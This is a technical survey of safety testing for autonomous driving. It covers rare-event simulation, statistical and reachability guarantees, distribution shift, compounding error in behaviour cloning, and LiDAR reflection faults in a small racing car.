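The base model in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* combines models of human drivers, trained on US Department of Transportation recordings of highway traffic, with distributions of starting positions and speeds that the researchers chose themselves. In each round, the search method, called the cross-entropy method, simulates a batch of scenarios, finds the most dangerous ones and shifts the sampling distribution towards them. In scenarios drawn from the resulting distribution, surrounding vehicles boxed in the tested car, and those behind it drove about 20% faster. Sampling from this distribution produced 2 to 20 times as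 many dangerous events as ordinary sampling.

The team points out that the search still finds dangerous scenarios efficiently even when the base model is inaccurate. An engineer can fix the weaknesses these scenarios reveal without knowing how often they would matter.

The sample-size rule does not apply directly to these estimates because weighted results can take values other than zero and one. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an estimator with error bounds for a finite number of weighted samples. These bounds account for sampling randomness but not for errors in the base model.

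### An early test of openpilot

Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019), in *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, soon applied the approach to openpilot, Comma AI's open-source highway driver-assistance system, which was then installed in more than 4,500 vehicles. The result is out of date, since Comma AI has changed how it trains the system and uses a learned simulator, but it shows what goes into a safety figure computed in a simulator.

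The simulated scenario had six vehicles on a one-kilometre stretch of highway in CARLA, and each run lasted up to ten seconds. A run failed if the time to collision, the time until two vehicles would touch at their current velocities, fell below 0.1 seconds.

The team used a method called multilevel splitting, which estimates the probability of a rare event by breaking it into a series of less rare ones. It first estimates how often the time to collision falls below a generous limit. Starting from those runs, it then estimates how often the time falls below a stricter limit, and so on. If each of four steps has a probability of one in ten, the final event has a probability of one in 10,000. At every step, the method discards the safest runs and replaces them with altered copies of the more dangerous ones.

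The estimated failure rate was about one in 10,000 runs. At an average speed of 20 metres per second, a ten-second run covers 200 metres, so this rate equals about one failure per 1,250 miles. The team checked its method against ordinary sampling with 160,000 runs, which would produce only about 16 failures at that rate.

Many failures occurred when low sun or heavy rain blinded the camera. In one crash, the vision system correctly reported high uncertainty about the position of the car ahead, but the planner used this information poorly and accelerated into the car. Testing either component alone could have missed the problem.

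The estimate could be too high because the test left out two parts of the product. Most cars with openpilot also had radar, which CARLA could not simulate, and the test did not include the driver-monitoring system, which disengages openpilot when the driver looks away. The rate also describes openpilot without a driver to step in, although the product relies on one.

The weather is another weak point because few places have a climate like the simulated one. Norden and colleagues took their traffic model from highway recordings but set the weather by formula. In their simulations, it rains in about 42% of runs, always at 70 or more on CARLA's scale, and the sun never sets.

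How much this matters depends on the conditions in which the failures occur. Suppose two thirds of them happened in rain. If it rained on 5% of drives instead of 42%, with everything else unchanged, the failure rate would fall from one in 1,250 miles to about one in 2,000. Night driving could raise the rate, but the test provides no information about that. The team warns that no search algorithm can correct for unrealistic rendering or unrealistic models of human behaviour.

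### A commercial truck with assumed sensor errors

In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) applied these searches to a more capable system, the planner of a commercial self-driving truck. They tested it while another vehicle cut in ahead of the truck, and dropped the noise-free assumption by adding random errors to the position at which the truck perceived that vehicle.

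In 2,000 ordinary runs, the truck never crashed. One search method uses reinforcement learning to find errors that cause a collision, and it produced crashes in 94.6% of its 300 test runs. Another trains a generative model on the most dangerous errors found so far, and it produced crashes in 3.1% of runs (nine runs). Its errors were far more likely to occur under the assumed noise than the first method's. In four of those nine runs, the truck could no longer have braked in time, and the team attributes the other five crashes to the planner.

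None of these percentages is a crash rate. By the rule of three, the 2,000 crash-free runs are compatible with a crash probability of up to about one in 670. The team did not convert the search results into a probability.

Such a probability would also have depended on the noise model. Warner and colleagues assumed normally distributed errors that grow with distance, without measuring the truck's sensors, and treated this as an upper bound for any sensor that meets its specification. The assumption is questionable because the model scores the error at each time step separately, and so assigns an extremely low probability to a long run of errors in the same direction. A real tracking system could place a vehicle slightly too far away at every step for two seconds, and those small errors would be dangerous in combination.

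### Guarantees for controllers that use cameras

The Oxford guarantee averages over whatever weather the simulator samples. A newer approach replaces part of this average with a worst case. *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, AAAI 2026) introduces this approach and tests it on simulated lane following, aircraft taxiing and drone flight, and on a small physical car.

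The method first trains an image generator, a neural network that produces a camera image from the vehicle's state and ten other numbers. These numbers represent everything else that affects the image, such as lighting and road texture. The method then draws N starting states at random. For each one, it computes a range that contains every command the controller could give for any image the generator can produce. A model of the vehicle's motion turns these commands into a range of possible next states, and the calculation repeats for K steps. A starting state passes if no state in these ranges is unsafe.

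If V of the N starting states pass, then with a confidence of 1 − δ

P(safe for K steps) ≥ V/N − √(ln(2/δ)/(2N))

The subtracted term is the Oxford error margin θ, found by solving the sample-size rule for θ. With the team's 2,000 starting states and 95% confidence, θ is about 0.03, so the guarantee is at most about 97% even if every starting state passes.

The worst-case step is an improvement because a tester no longer needs to know how often it rains, provided that the generator can produce the images the camera would record in rain. The statistical bound is "distribution-free", which means that the starting states may follow any distribution, but they must still be independent samples from the one the vehicle will meet in use. If a real car drifts towards the edge of its lane more often than in the sampled states, the bound no longer applies.

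The result also requires an accurate model of the vehicle's motion and, for every real image, a generated image within a fixed distance of it. Ma and colleagues tested the second condition by searching for the closest generated image to each test image. The average error was small with ten numbers or more, but the condition applies to the worst image in any state and environment. The average can be small even if the generator reproduces one rare kind of weather poorly. The driving tasks also use greyscale images of only 8 by 16 pixels. For the physical car, the team adapted the generator with 400 real images it labelled by hand.

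Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, avoid a learned generator. They render the same view in CARLA in clear weather and in fog, at night or with a low sun, and blend the two images:

image(s) = clear image + s × (disturbed image − clear image), with s between 0 and 1

The software bounds the steering error for every value of s at once. At 20 miles per hour, the allowed lasting error is 0.84 degrees, derived from the lane width and an assumed reaction time fitted to simulated drives. The method found conditions that broke a network trained only in clear weather, without driving it again. It also showed that checking only the original images is not enough, because a network can pass at both ends of the range of s and have its worst case in between.

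The study does not cover rain, the weather in which Monte Carlo dropout failed, because CARLA draws rain with a random element that a blend of two fixed images cannot represent. The fog results also call for caution, because the network might react differently to a half-strength blend than to a rendering of thin fog. The team abandoned a formula for fog because the network reacted to it far more strongly than to CARLA's fog, although the images looked similar.

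Other work makes the statistical check part of training. *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (Curcio, Cao and Caccamo, 2026) alternates between improving a controller in simulation and verifying it, and gradually enlarges the region of operation in which the controller passes. This method repairs failures as well as counting them, but whether the verified region is safe in reality still depends on the simulator.

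### Allowing for a bounded shift

Distributionally robust methods assume only that the real distribution is within a fixed distance of the simulated one, not that the two are identical. Their guarantee holds for the worst distribution within that distance.

Most of them use the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. This suits physical quantities better than total variation does. If a simulated car always stops in 20 metres and the real one always stops in 20.01, the Wasserstein distance is one centimetre, but the total variation distance is 1, its maximum, because the two outcomes never coincide.

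Even a small permitted shift in the distribution can account for most of the risk of a rare failure. Standard rare-event methods need exact knowledge of the distribution. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Rare-Event Simulation* (Ahn, Chen and Zheng, 2026) shows how to compute the worst-case failure probability across the permitted shifts. This equals the probability, under the original distribution, of a larger event that includes near misses as well as failures. The size of the permitted shift determines how close to failure a near miss must be to count.

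Suppose a car's deviation from its planned path follows a normal distribution, and the car fails when the deviation reaches five standard deviations. The failure probability is then about one in 3.5 million. The study measures Wasserstein distance as the root of the average squared movement. If the distribution can shift by one hundredth of a standard deviation under this measure, the study's formula gives a worst-case failure probability of about one in 11,000.

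If engineers improve the car so that it fails only at six standard deviations, the original probability falls to one in a billion, about 290 times lower, but the worst-case probability falls only to about one in 32,000, roughly a third of what it was. Beyond a certain point, making failures rarer in simulation does little to reduce the worst-case probability unless the permitted shift also shrinks.

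The size of the shift therefore needs its own evidence. Gahlawat and colleagues use a controller that continually compensates for differences between the real system and its model. This limits the shift in the distribution of states to an amount they can calculate beforehand, without samples from the real distribution. For this to work, the known part of the system must be stable, the unknown forces must not grow too quickly, and the controller must be able to measure the system's state. The method does not cover errors in recognising pedestrians.

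A controller can correct its own car but not other people's driving, so the surroundings need different treatment. *Distributionally Robust Planning with L1 Adaptive Control* (2026) combines a permitted shift for the vehicle, which comes from the controller's guarantee, with one for the environment, which comes from a statistical bound based on a finite number of samples. If an attacker changes the conditions, the guarantee still holds as long as the change stays within the permitted shift. But samples of ordinary traffic can't be used to estimate how far an attacker would go.

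## Learning to steer from demonstrations without mistakes

In the cases so far, the distribution shifted because something outside the policy changed, such as the weather or traffic. A policy trained by behaviour cloning can also cause a shift itself, even if the road and weather stay the same. Its training data come from an expert that stays in the middle of its lane, so they contain no examples of getting back there. The policy's first small error then takes the car somewhere the data don't determine the right command. The data cover a narrower strip of road when the expert drives more precisely.

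Demonstrations without mistakes can fully satisfy the noise-free assumption. Because the car does exactly what the expert commands, it never ends up in a position that the expert would have to correct.

### One steering error, step by step

Suppose a car 1.8 metres wide drives in the middle of a lane 3.5 metres wide, which leaves 85 centimetres on each side. The policy gives ten commands per second, and one slightly wrong command puts the car one centimetre off centre. The expert would remove a tenth of the deviation with each command. A policy that ignores the deviation would leave the car one centimetre off centre, and one that steers slightly the wrong way might increase the deviation by 5% with each command.

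| Time since the error | Expert's response | No response | Slightly wrong response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 1 cm | 1 cm | 1 cm |
| 1 s | 0.35 cm | 1 cm | 1.6 cm |
| 5 s | 0.005 cm | 1 cm | 11 cm |
| 9.2 s | almost zero | 1 cm | 89 cm, out of the lane |

An open-loop test on the expert's recordings would give all three responses the same score, because the recorded car is always in the middle, where their commands are the same. Training on those recordings could produce any of the three.

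In practice, small errors recur. If every step adds a new one-centimetre error, the expert's response still keeps the deviation below ten centimetres, but with the slightly wrong response the car leaves its lane after 3.4 seconds. Engineers call this growing deviation compounding error.

### Growth with the square of the horizon

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the guarantee for behaviour cloning gets worse with the square of the horizon, the number of time steps in the task. Ordinary supervised learning assumes that a prediction has no effect on the next input, but a steering command changes the next camera image.

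Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the result. Let T be the horizon, and let ε be the probability that the policy chooses a different action from the expert in the situations the expert encounters. Each step has a cost between 0 and 1, and J is the expected total cost of a drive. Then

J(policy) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

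The bound grows with T² because the first mistake can happen at any of the T steps, and every step after it can also go wrong. With 100 steps and an ε of 1 in 10,000, the bound allows an extra cost of 1, equivalent to one completely wrong step per drive. With 1,000 steps and the same ε, it allows 100. The bound is a worst case, but it is tight, meaning that the cost does grow this fast in some problems.

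The same paper introduced DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, which collects data where the policy actually goes:

1. The expert drives, and the developers train a first policy on the recordings.
2. The policy drives, while the expert states the correct action for every situation the policy gets into.
3. The developers add these examples to the earlier ones, train a new policy on the whole set and repeat from step 2.

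DAgger's extra cost is about uTε′ plus a constant, where ε′ is the error of the best policy on the situations encountered during DAgger's training, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to T. On a cliff road, where one wrong action can ruin the rest of the drive, u can be as large as T, and the growth is quadratic again.

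Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in a kart-racing game on a track that floats in space, so a badly steered kart falls off. A human supplied the correct steering. With plain cloning, more laps of expert driving did not reduce falls, because the laps were nearly identical and contained no recoveries. DAgger added one lap of new data per training round, and the kart almost never fell after five rounds and never fell after 15.

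Using DAgger on a real road would require letting a half-trained policy drive while a person judges the right steering angle at each moment. A simulator avoids this danger, and if the expert is a program, it can label any situation instantly.

### Exponential growth when steering is continuous

The T²ε bound counts any difference from the expert's action as a mistake, however small. That works for a choice between a few buttons, but not for a continuous steering angle. If the expert steers 3.2 degrees and the policy steers 3.2001, the bound counts a mistake, so ε is practically always 1 and the bound is useless. Foster, Block and Misra found in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that a suitable training objective can avoid the quadratic growth in some settings. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) point out in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that this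 result also depends on matching the expert in a sense that is unattainable when a deterministic expert chooses from a continuous range.

Their own theorem concerns two quantities. The imitation error is the difference between the policy's commands and the expert's, measured along the expert's own drives. The execution error is the extra cost when the policy drives. The theorem assumes the following:

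- The system is smooth and deterministic, but the learner does not know its equations.
- The system is stable, both by itself and under the expert's control, so the effect of any disturbance dies away exponentially.
- The expert is smooth and deterministic, and its demonstrations contain no noise.
- The learner receives n demonstrations of H steps each, and cannot try anything out or consult the expert again.
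- The learned policy is "simple". Its command depends only on the current state and varies smoothly with it, and any randomness it adds is the same in every state.

The theorem constructs a family of problems that meet these conditions. In all of them, some algorithm can reduce the imitation error to a multiple of εₙ, a quantity that shrinks as n grows. But for every algorithm that produces simple policies, there is a problem in the family where the execution error is at least

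C × min(1.05^H × εₙ, 1/(ML²))

C is a constant, L limits how quickly the policy's command can change with the state, and M limits how quickly that rate of change can itself vary with the state.

"Exponential in horizon" means that each extra step multiplies the error. The factor 1.05^H is about 11 for 50 steps, 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200 steps. Going from 50 to 200 steps multiplies H² by 16, but it multiplies 1.05^H by about 1,500. If doubling the data halves εₙ, keeping the error the same requires ten times as many demonstrations for every additional 47 steps. The growth stops only when it reaches the second term in the formula.

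Stability does not necessarily prevent this. A stable system settles down when the policy does nothing, but a policy that imitates the expert has to issue commands, and those commands change how the system behaves.

The proof uses two systems whose demonstrations look identical. In both, a small deviation x can arise in a direction for which the demonstrations show no corrections. Once the policy copies the commands that the demonstrations do show, only its own response a to the deviation remains undetermined. With one choice of the proof's parameter, the deviation changes at each step as follows:

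System A: next x = (1.2 + a) × x

System B: next x = (−0.95 + a) × x

To shrink the deviation, a must be below −0.2 in system A but above −0.05 in system B, so no single value works for both. The best compromise is −0.125, which makes the deviation grow by 7.5% per step in either system. The experts avoid this problem because each responds to its own system. The expert in A uses −1.2 and the expert in B uses 0.95, and each removes the deviation in one step. Using either expert's value in the other system would more than double the deviation at every step.

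System A is stable without commands because another part of its state counteracts the deviation. The expert's commands cancel that effect and replace it with the expert's own correction. A policy trained on the demonstrations copies the cancellation, but the demonstrations never include the correction.

More complicated policies can avoid this particular difficulty. For example, a policy that alternates between two opposite responses will soon use one that suits the real system. But no such method works in general if the system is unstable without control. Simchowitz and colleagues construct problems of this kind in which the error can double at every step, up to a limit, regardless of the learning algorithm or type of policy.

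The team also trained networks on a simulated version of the stable construction. As training went on, error on held-out expert data fell while closed-loop error rose. Purely random commands did better than every learned policy because the system's stability kept their effects from building up.

Another theorem in the paper shows that plain behaviour cloning works if the expert's states are sufficiently spread out at every step. The bound on the execution error then grows only in proportion to the horizon. "Spread out" means roughly that the states have a smooth probability density over a region, with little probability near its edge, so that the data also determine how the command should change with the state. An expert that holds the exact centre of the lane does not produce such data. The expert must still be able to stabilise the system, but the system need not be stable by itself.

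These are worst-case results about constructed systems, including the 5% figure, and they do not show that any particular car behaves this way. They also concern learning from a fixed set of recordings. A developer with a simulator can let the policy drive and see what happens, at least to the simulated car.

### Action chunking and disturbed demonstrations

*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) analysed two remedies that robotics engineers already used. One changes how the policy acts, and the other changes the training data.

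In action chunking, the policy plans a sequence of commands from one observation and carries out several of them before observing again. This limits how often it can respond wrongly to the effects of its own earlier errors. Suppose a deviation shrinks by 10% per step without commands, and the policy mistakenly adds back 15% of whatever deviation it observes. If it reacts at every step, the deviation grows by 5% each time and is 1.63 times its original size after ten steps. If it reacts once and the next nine commands are zero, the deviation falls to 1.05 × 0.9⁹, or 41%, of its original size.

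Zhang and colleagues proved that if a policy's action chunks are long enough, its closed-loop error is at most a constant multiple of its imitation error, however long the task. The chunks can usually be short, because the required length grows only with the logarithm of the system's constants. The proof assumes that the system is stable without feedback and that the policy would stabilise the system it implicitly models, even if that differs from the real one.

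A car with its steering held straight does not meet the stability condition, because nothing brings it back to the middle of the lane. Robot arms often meet it, because a fast low-level controller moves the arm to whatever position the policy outputs. A driving policy that outputs a path for a conventional controller to track, as Bosch's does, may come closer to meeting the condition than one that outputs steering angles.

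The experiments fit this explanation. When a simulated robot arm had to hang up a tool, carrying out slightly longer chunks greatly increased its success rate. Predicting long sequences but using only the first command did not have the same effect. On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner that is unstable without feedback, chunking severely hurt performance.

For unstable systems, the team analysed demonstrations in which the system executes the expert's command with a random disturbance added, while the recording keeps the original command. The disturbance pushes the system off course, and the following steps show how the expert brings it back. This works without repeated rounds of expert feedback because the disturbance enters through the same controls as the policy's errors, and so produces the most data in the directions where those errors grow fastest.

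The resulting bound is proportional to the horizon times the imitation error, divided by the square of the noise level. The imitation error is measured on an equal mix of disturbed and undisturbed drives. The bound requires smooth dynamics, a smooth policy, an expert that can stabilise the system, and noise below a limit that depends on how smooth the system is. The undisturbed drives matter because noise shifts the average path of a nonlinear system, so a policy trained only on disturbed drives can retain an error that no amount of data will remove.

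On HalfCheetah, this method performed about as well as DAgger, although the team collected all the data in one go. Stronger noise worked better, within limits. The proportion of undisturbed drives made little difference once there were enough disturbed ones.

### Recovery data in driving projects

Developers of driving policies encountered the problem well before this theory existed. For the self-driving company Waymo, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018), in *ChauffeurNet*, trained a network on about 30 million examples from real driving, or about 60 days of it. The network received a top-down picture of the road and surrounding vehicles, so it did not have to interpret camera images, and it output a path for a separate controller to follow. Even so, pure cloning was not enough, and the network could get stuck behind a parked car or hit it.

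The team then created the mistakes its drivers had not made. It took a recorded path, shifted a point in the middle by up to half a metre in each direction and turned the car's heading by up to 60 degrees. It fitted a smooth curve through the shifted point and back to the original path. Some of these curves ran off the road or into other vehicles, so the team added penalties for both. It gave the altered examples a tenth of the weight of real ones so that the network would not learn to swerve.

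In closed-loop simulation, the team started the car off centre and at an angle on the approach to a bend, in 20 variations. The pure-cloning network recovered in none of them. Adding only the altered paths led to recovery in half, and the best versions, which also used the penalties, recovered in all 20. With a parked car in the way, the final version still collided in 10% of the scenarios, while all the others collided in about half. In some of these scenarios, the car started so fast that even a perfect driver might have collided.

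An open-loop test on 10,000 examples of ordinary expert driving reversed this ranking. The pure-cloning network's predicted paths were closer to the recorded ones than the final version's. On altered examples, the pure-cloning network made larger errors than the network trained with altered paths. An open-loop test can therefore reveal missing recovery behaviour if its examples include a car that is off course.

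The network also learned a shortcut from its own past motion. In the recordings, a car approaching a stop sign is already slowing down, so a network can learn to brake only when it is already braking, and in closed loop it would never start braking. Bansal and colleagues hid the past motion in half of the training examples to force the network to use the stop sign.

Codevilla, Santana and colleagues found a similar problem in CARLA in 2019, reported in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*. A stopped car in the recordings nearly always stays stopped in the next frame, so some policies stopped and never set off again. This happened more often as the training data grew. Policies trained on 10 hours of good demonstrations did better in most conditions than those trained on 100 hours, because the extra hours mostly repeated the same situations. The team also found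 that artificially altering training examples, known as augmentation, mattered less than earlier studies had reported. Changing only the random seed had a large effect, so a single training run is weak evidence for or against any of these remedies.

A simulator makes it easy to collect real recoveries, which would require swerving on a road if done with an actual car. In *Learning to Drive from Simulation without Real World Labels*, Bewley, Rigley and colleagues (2018) used a simple program as the expert. It steered according to the car's exact distance from the lane centre. They added as much random noise to its actions as they could while keeping the car mostly in its lane, and recorded how the expert responded from each new position.

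The resulting policy drove a real car for three kilometres on a private country road at 10 kilometres per hour without intervention. The other learned policies in the comparison needed intervention every 9 to 28 metres. The team attributes the success mainly to its method of translating between simulated and real images. The team did not train a version without the noise, so the result does not show how much the noise contributed.

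A policy that always drove straight ahead had the lowest average steering error on the real recordings, because the recorded road was mostly straight. Its error was 0.019, on a scale where full lock is 1, compared with 0.081 for the policy that drove three kilometres. However, the straight-ahead policy needed help every 23 metres.

### A car that does not steer as commanded

Recovery data do not protect against every later error. Pareigis and Maaß trained PilotNet, the network the Oxford team also used, in CARLA with perfectly calibrated steering (*Robust Neural Network for Sim-to-Real Gap in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, 2022). About half of the 12,000 images came from drives that started off-centre, so the data showed how to return to the lane. The trained network stayed within 11 centimetres of the reference path on average.

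The researchers then made the simulated wheels point 7.5 degrees further left than commanded. The average error rose to 98 centimetres, and the car drove on or close to the centre line. This test violated the assumption that the car executes its commands exactly.

PilotNet chooses a steering angle from a single image. With the fault, the car drives straight only when the network commands 7.5 degrees to the right. The network gives that command only when the image shows the car well to the left, so the car settles roughly there. The network can steer back toward the lane from the left, but to keep the car centered it would also have to apply a constant correction in the middle of the lane.

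Pareigis and Maaß built a second version, which takes three consecutive images and outputs a change in the steering angle. It can keep adding small changes until the car is back on course, so a constant fault has little lasting effect. Its average error was 55 centimetres without the fault and 57 with it. A developer who tested only with perfect steering would have chosen the original PilotNet, which was five times as accurate under that condition. The published comparison covers only one short simulated test map and one size of fault.

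### When noise helps and when it harms

Whether noise in demonstrations helps depends mainly on whether the recording keeps the steering the expert intended or the steering that resulted. Suppose the expert wants to steer 2 degrees right, but a random disturbance of 3 degrees to the left turns the wheels 1 degree left. Recording 2 degrees right pairs the situation with the correct answer, and the car's new position leads to another useful example. Recording 1 degree left pairs the situation with a wrong answer, so the policy learns to copy the disturbance.

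Zhang and colleagues compared these two kinds of recording on HalfCheetah. Disturbances of about 0.4, on controls that range from −1 to 1, improved the policy when the labels were clean but were catastrophic when the disturbed commands were used as labels. Random label errors slow learning but can average out over enough data, while a constant error never averages out.

Useful noise therefore breaks the noise-free assumption only for the executed action, which is easy to arrange in a simulator. ChauffeurNet's altered paths are an intermediate case because no expert drove them, and a smooth curve back to the lane is only a guess at what a good driver would do. This is one reason for their low weight and for the added penalties. Noise in the policy's observations is a separate problem because it can hide the deviation that the policy has to correct.

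### What a low imitation error can support

Suppose a developer reports that a policy's action differs from the expert's in only one of every 100,000 recorded frames, and that the policy chooses from a fixed list of actions, so the classical bound applies. If no mistake led to another, a ten-minute trip of 6,000 steps would contain 0.06 wrong steps on average. The T²ε bound allows up to 360 wrong steps, or 36 seconds of wrong driving, on that trip and 3.6 wrong steps on a one-minute trip. The same imitation error can therefore carry very different levels of risk, depending on the length of the trip and whether the policy can recover from mistakes.

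An average error in degrees does not provide even that bound for a continuous steering angle. The developer would also need evidence that the demonstrations cover the states around the expert's path, or that the policy stabilises the car. More drives from the same careful expert would not provide either kind of evidence. Choosing the version with the lowest validation error can make the result worse, as it would have in the experiment by Simchowitz and colleagues.

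A low imitation error therefore does not estimate S(F), the failure probability in the simulator, still less the real failure probability. A closed-loop test does estimate S(F), including the effect of any compounding error in the simulated trips. But if the simulated car always starts in the middle of its lane and obeys every command exactly, the test may contain too few of the small deviations from which errors compound. ChauffeurNet's pure-cloning network did well in closed-loop tests of lane following, stop signs and red lights, with 20 scenarios for each. Its inability to recover showed up only when the testers started the car off course.

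## A model racing car whose laser sensor was assumed to be clean

A policy can only correct a deviation that its sensors detect. In 2020, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania published proofs that ten neural networks would steer a small car round a corner without coming near a wall. The proofs assumed that the car's laser scanner measured every distance correctly. In a real corridor with reflective surfaces, the car hit a wall in 36 of 100 runs using the same networks.

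Two of the researchers, working with others, later learned the scanner's faults from recordings of the real runs, trained a filter to remove them, and proved that one network would be safe with the filter. The new proof depends on how well 115 short recordings represent the corridor.

### A proof for exact distances

The car comes from F1/10, a competition for autonomous racing cars at one-tenth scale. Its LiDAR scanner sends out laser rays and measures the distance to the first surface each one hits. Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2020), in *Case Study*, trained networks to steer from these distances alone. Twelve of the networks used 21 of the 1,081 rays in a full scan. Ten times a second, each network output a steering angle of up to 15 degrees to either side. The throttle was constant, and the car reached about 2.4 metres per second.

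The team trained the networks by reinforcement learning in a simulated corridor with right-angled turns. Each step without a crash earned 10 points, and a crash lost 100. On the straights, each crash-free step also lost 0.05 times the square of the steering angle. The team used two training algorithms, DDPG and TD3. Both train another network to predict future reward, and TD3 uses two such networks to make training more stable.

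The proofs used reachability analysis, the kind of step-by-step calculation of possible states that Ma and colleagues used for cameras, but started from a whole range of positions instead of sampled ones. The calculated range of states widens as approximation errors build up, so the team divided the 20-centimetre starting range into intervals of 0.5 or 0.2 centimetres and checked each separately.

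For ten of the twelve networks, the software proved that the simulated car would stay at least 30 centimetres from the walls for seven seconds, long enough to get round the first corner. The calculation did not finish for the other two. Near a corner, a ray might hit either of two walls, and the software has to follow both possibilities. It could handle only about 40 rays.

Within the model, this result is stronger than an estimate from random runs because it covers every starting position in the range. The simulated failure probability, S(F), is exactly zero. But the model assumed that every ray returned the true distance, calculated from the geometry of the corridor. This was nearly right for most real rays, and over 90% of the unreflected ones came within 5 centimetres of the prediction. A reflected ray, however, looks like open space, so a wall 75 centimetres away can read as 5 metres,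 the longest distance in the model.

### Crashes in the real corridor

The team used each network to drive the car ten times in a real corridor of the same dimensions with most reflective surfaces covered, and ten times with them exposed. The totals below group the networks by how finely the software had to divide the starting range.

| Result in simulation | Networks | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, surfaces exposed |
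|---|---|---|---|
| Proved safe with 0.5 cm slices | 7 | 64 of 70 | 52 of 70 |
| Proved safe with 0.2 cm slices | 3 | 26 of 30 | 12 of 30 |
| Calculation did not finish | 2 | 19 of 20 | 8 of 20 |

With the surfaces covered, networks with a proof did no better than the two without one. The team attributes the remaining crashes to LiDAR faults it couldn't eliminate. With the surfaces exposed, one network with a proof crashed in all ten runs. The real test was also more lenient than the proof, because it counted a run as safe if the car didn't touch a wall.

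The slice size was a better indicator of crashes than the existence of a proof. A network that needs finer slices is more sensitive to small changes in its input, and these networks crashed more often, but one network that passed with coarse slices had only two safe runs in ten.

The inequality R(F) ≤ S(F) + d(R, S) means that when S(F) is zero, the distance d(R, S) between simulator and corridor is at least the real crash probability. For that network, ten crashes in ten runs put the crash probability above 74% at 95% confidence, so the distance was more than 0.74 out of a maximum of 1.

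Ivanov and colleagues reproduced the pattern in simulation by deleting five rays near the corner. The network that had always crashed among exposed surfaces was then safe in 24% of simulated runs, and one that had completed nine real runs safely was safe in 83%. But they could not train a network to withstand these faults, even though they randomised the starting conditions and added measurement noise. They suggest trying other designs, such as networks with memory.

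Adding ordinary measurement noise during training is a poor substitute for simulating reflections. *Efficient Real-World Autonomous Racing via Attenuated Residual Policy Optimization* (2026) describes training for the same type of car with normally distributed noise on the LiDAR, speed and rotation readings. If such noise had a standard deviation of 5 centimetres, reading 5 metres instead of 75 centimetres would be an error of 85 standard deviations, which training would practically never produce.

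*On learning racing policies with reinforcement learning* (2025) leaves sensor errors out of the control problem by assuming perfect knowledge of the car's state, and relies on domain randomization for the transfer to reality. By contrast, *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025) uses a network from the Pennsylvania study and treats three or five missing rays as a distribution shift that a monitor should handle.

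### Learning the faults from recordings

Cleaveland, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, used the corridor recordings to train a generative network that produces a LiDAR scan for any position of the car. They then trained six new steering networks on nearly clean scans and simulated each network 50,000 times with each LiDAR model. All six looked safe with the scans used in training, but unsafe with the generative network's scans and also when five random rays were missing.

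The team also ranked the networks by how close the car came to the wall in the worst tenth of runs. The network that did best on clean scans did worst on the learned ones, so a developer who used the clean simulator to choose a network for the corridor would have picked the wrong one.

The team also used the risk with missing rays and the difference between the two sets of simulated paths to calculate upper bounds on risk under the learned scans. The bounds were correct but very loose. They allowed the car to pass the safety limit by 0.8 to 2 metres in a corridor 1.5 metres wide, while the simulated figures were 5 to 12 centimetres.

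Waite, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems*, went further and put a learned noise model inside the proof. They kept the exact geometric model of the corridor and learned only which rays go wrong:

1. They took 115 recorded runs, about ten from each of the twelve original networks. The recordings contained scans but no positions, so the team estimated the car's position and heading from the scans.
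2. For each position, they compared the real scan with the exact one and labelled a ray as faulty if the difference exceeded a threshold.
3. They trained a classifier to predict the faulty rays from the car's position, its heading and the exact scan. The noise model sets those rays to the maximum range.
4. They trained a filter, a small network that turns a faulty scan back into a clean one.
5. They ran the reachability analysis on the whole loop, in which the noise model corrupts the exact scan, the filter repairs it, and the original network steers.

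The team chose a classifier because, when a ray is reflected, its reading jumps straight from the wall distance to the maximum. A neural network that generates distances is continuous, so it would also produce values in between that never occur, and the proof would have to cover them.

Waite and colleagues call such reflections "adversarial noise", meaning large errors that change abruptly from place to place, unlike "benign" noise, such as blur, which changes gradually. Nobody attacks the car in this study, so the reflections violate the noise-free assumption but not the non-adversarial one. An attacker who spoofed the sensor could choose the most harmful rays, and the proof doesn't cover that.

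### How well the noise model matches reality

To check the noise model, the team simulated the original networks without the filter and compared their safe runs with the real ones. The comparison covered five classifier sizes, from three layers of 100 units to six layers of 200.

| Network | Real runs | 3×100 | 4×100 | 5×100 | 6×100 | 6×200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c1 | 80% | 88% | 83% | 88% | 82% | 97% |
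| c2 | 90% | 75% | 80% | 92% | 77% | 74% |
| c3 | 90% | 85% | 78% | 98% | 91% | 91% |
| c4 | 0% | 29% | 29% | 29% | 32% | 27% |

The noise models correctly separate c4 from the others, which the clean simulator would not have done. But with them, c4 is safe in more than a quarter of simulated runs, although it never completed a run safely in the real corridor. With only about ten real runs per network, part of this difference could be chance. A network that is safe 29% of the time would crash in all ten runs about one time in 30.

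Chance is a less plausible explanation for the results of a network that appears only in the paper's appendix. The network was safe in 40% of real runs but in 88% of runs with the 5×100 model, which the proof used. If the true rate in real runs were 88%, a set of ten runs would include four or fewer safe ones about once in 2,500 sets.

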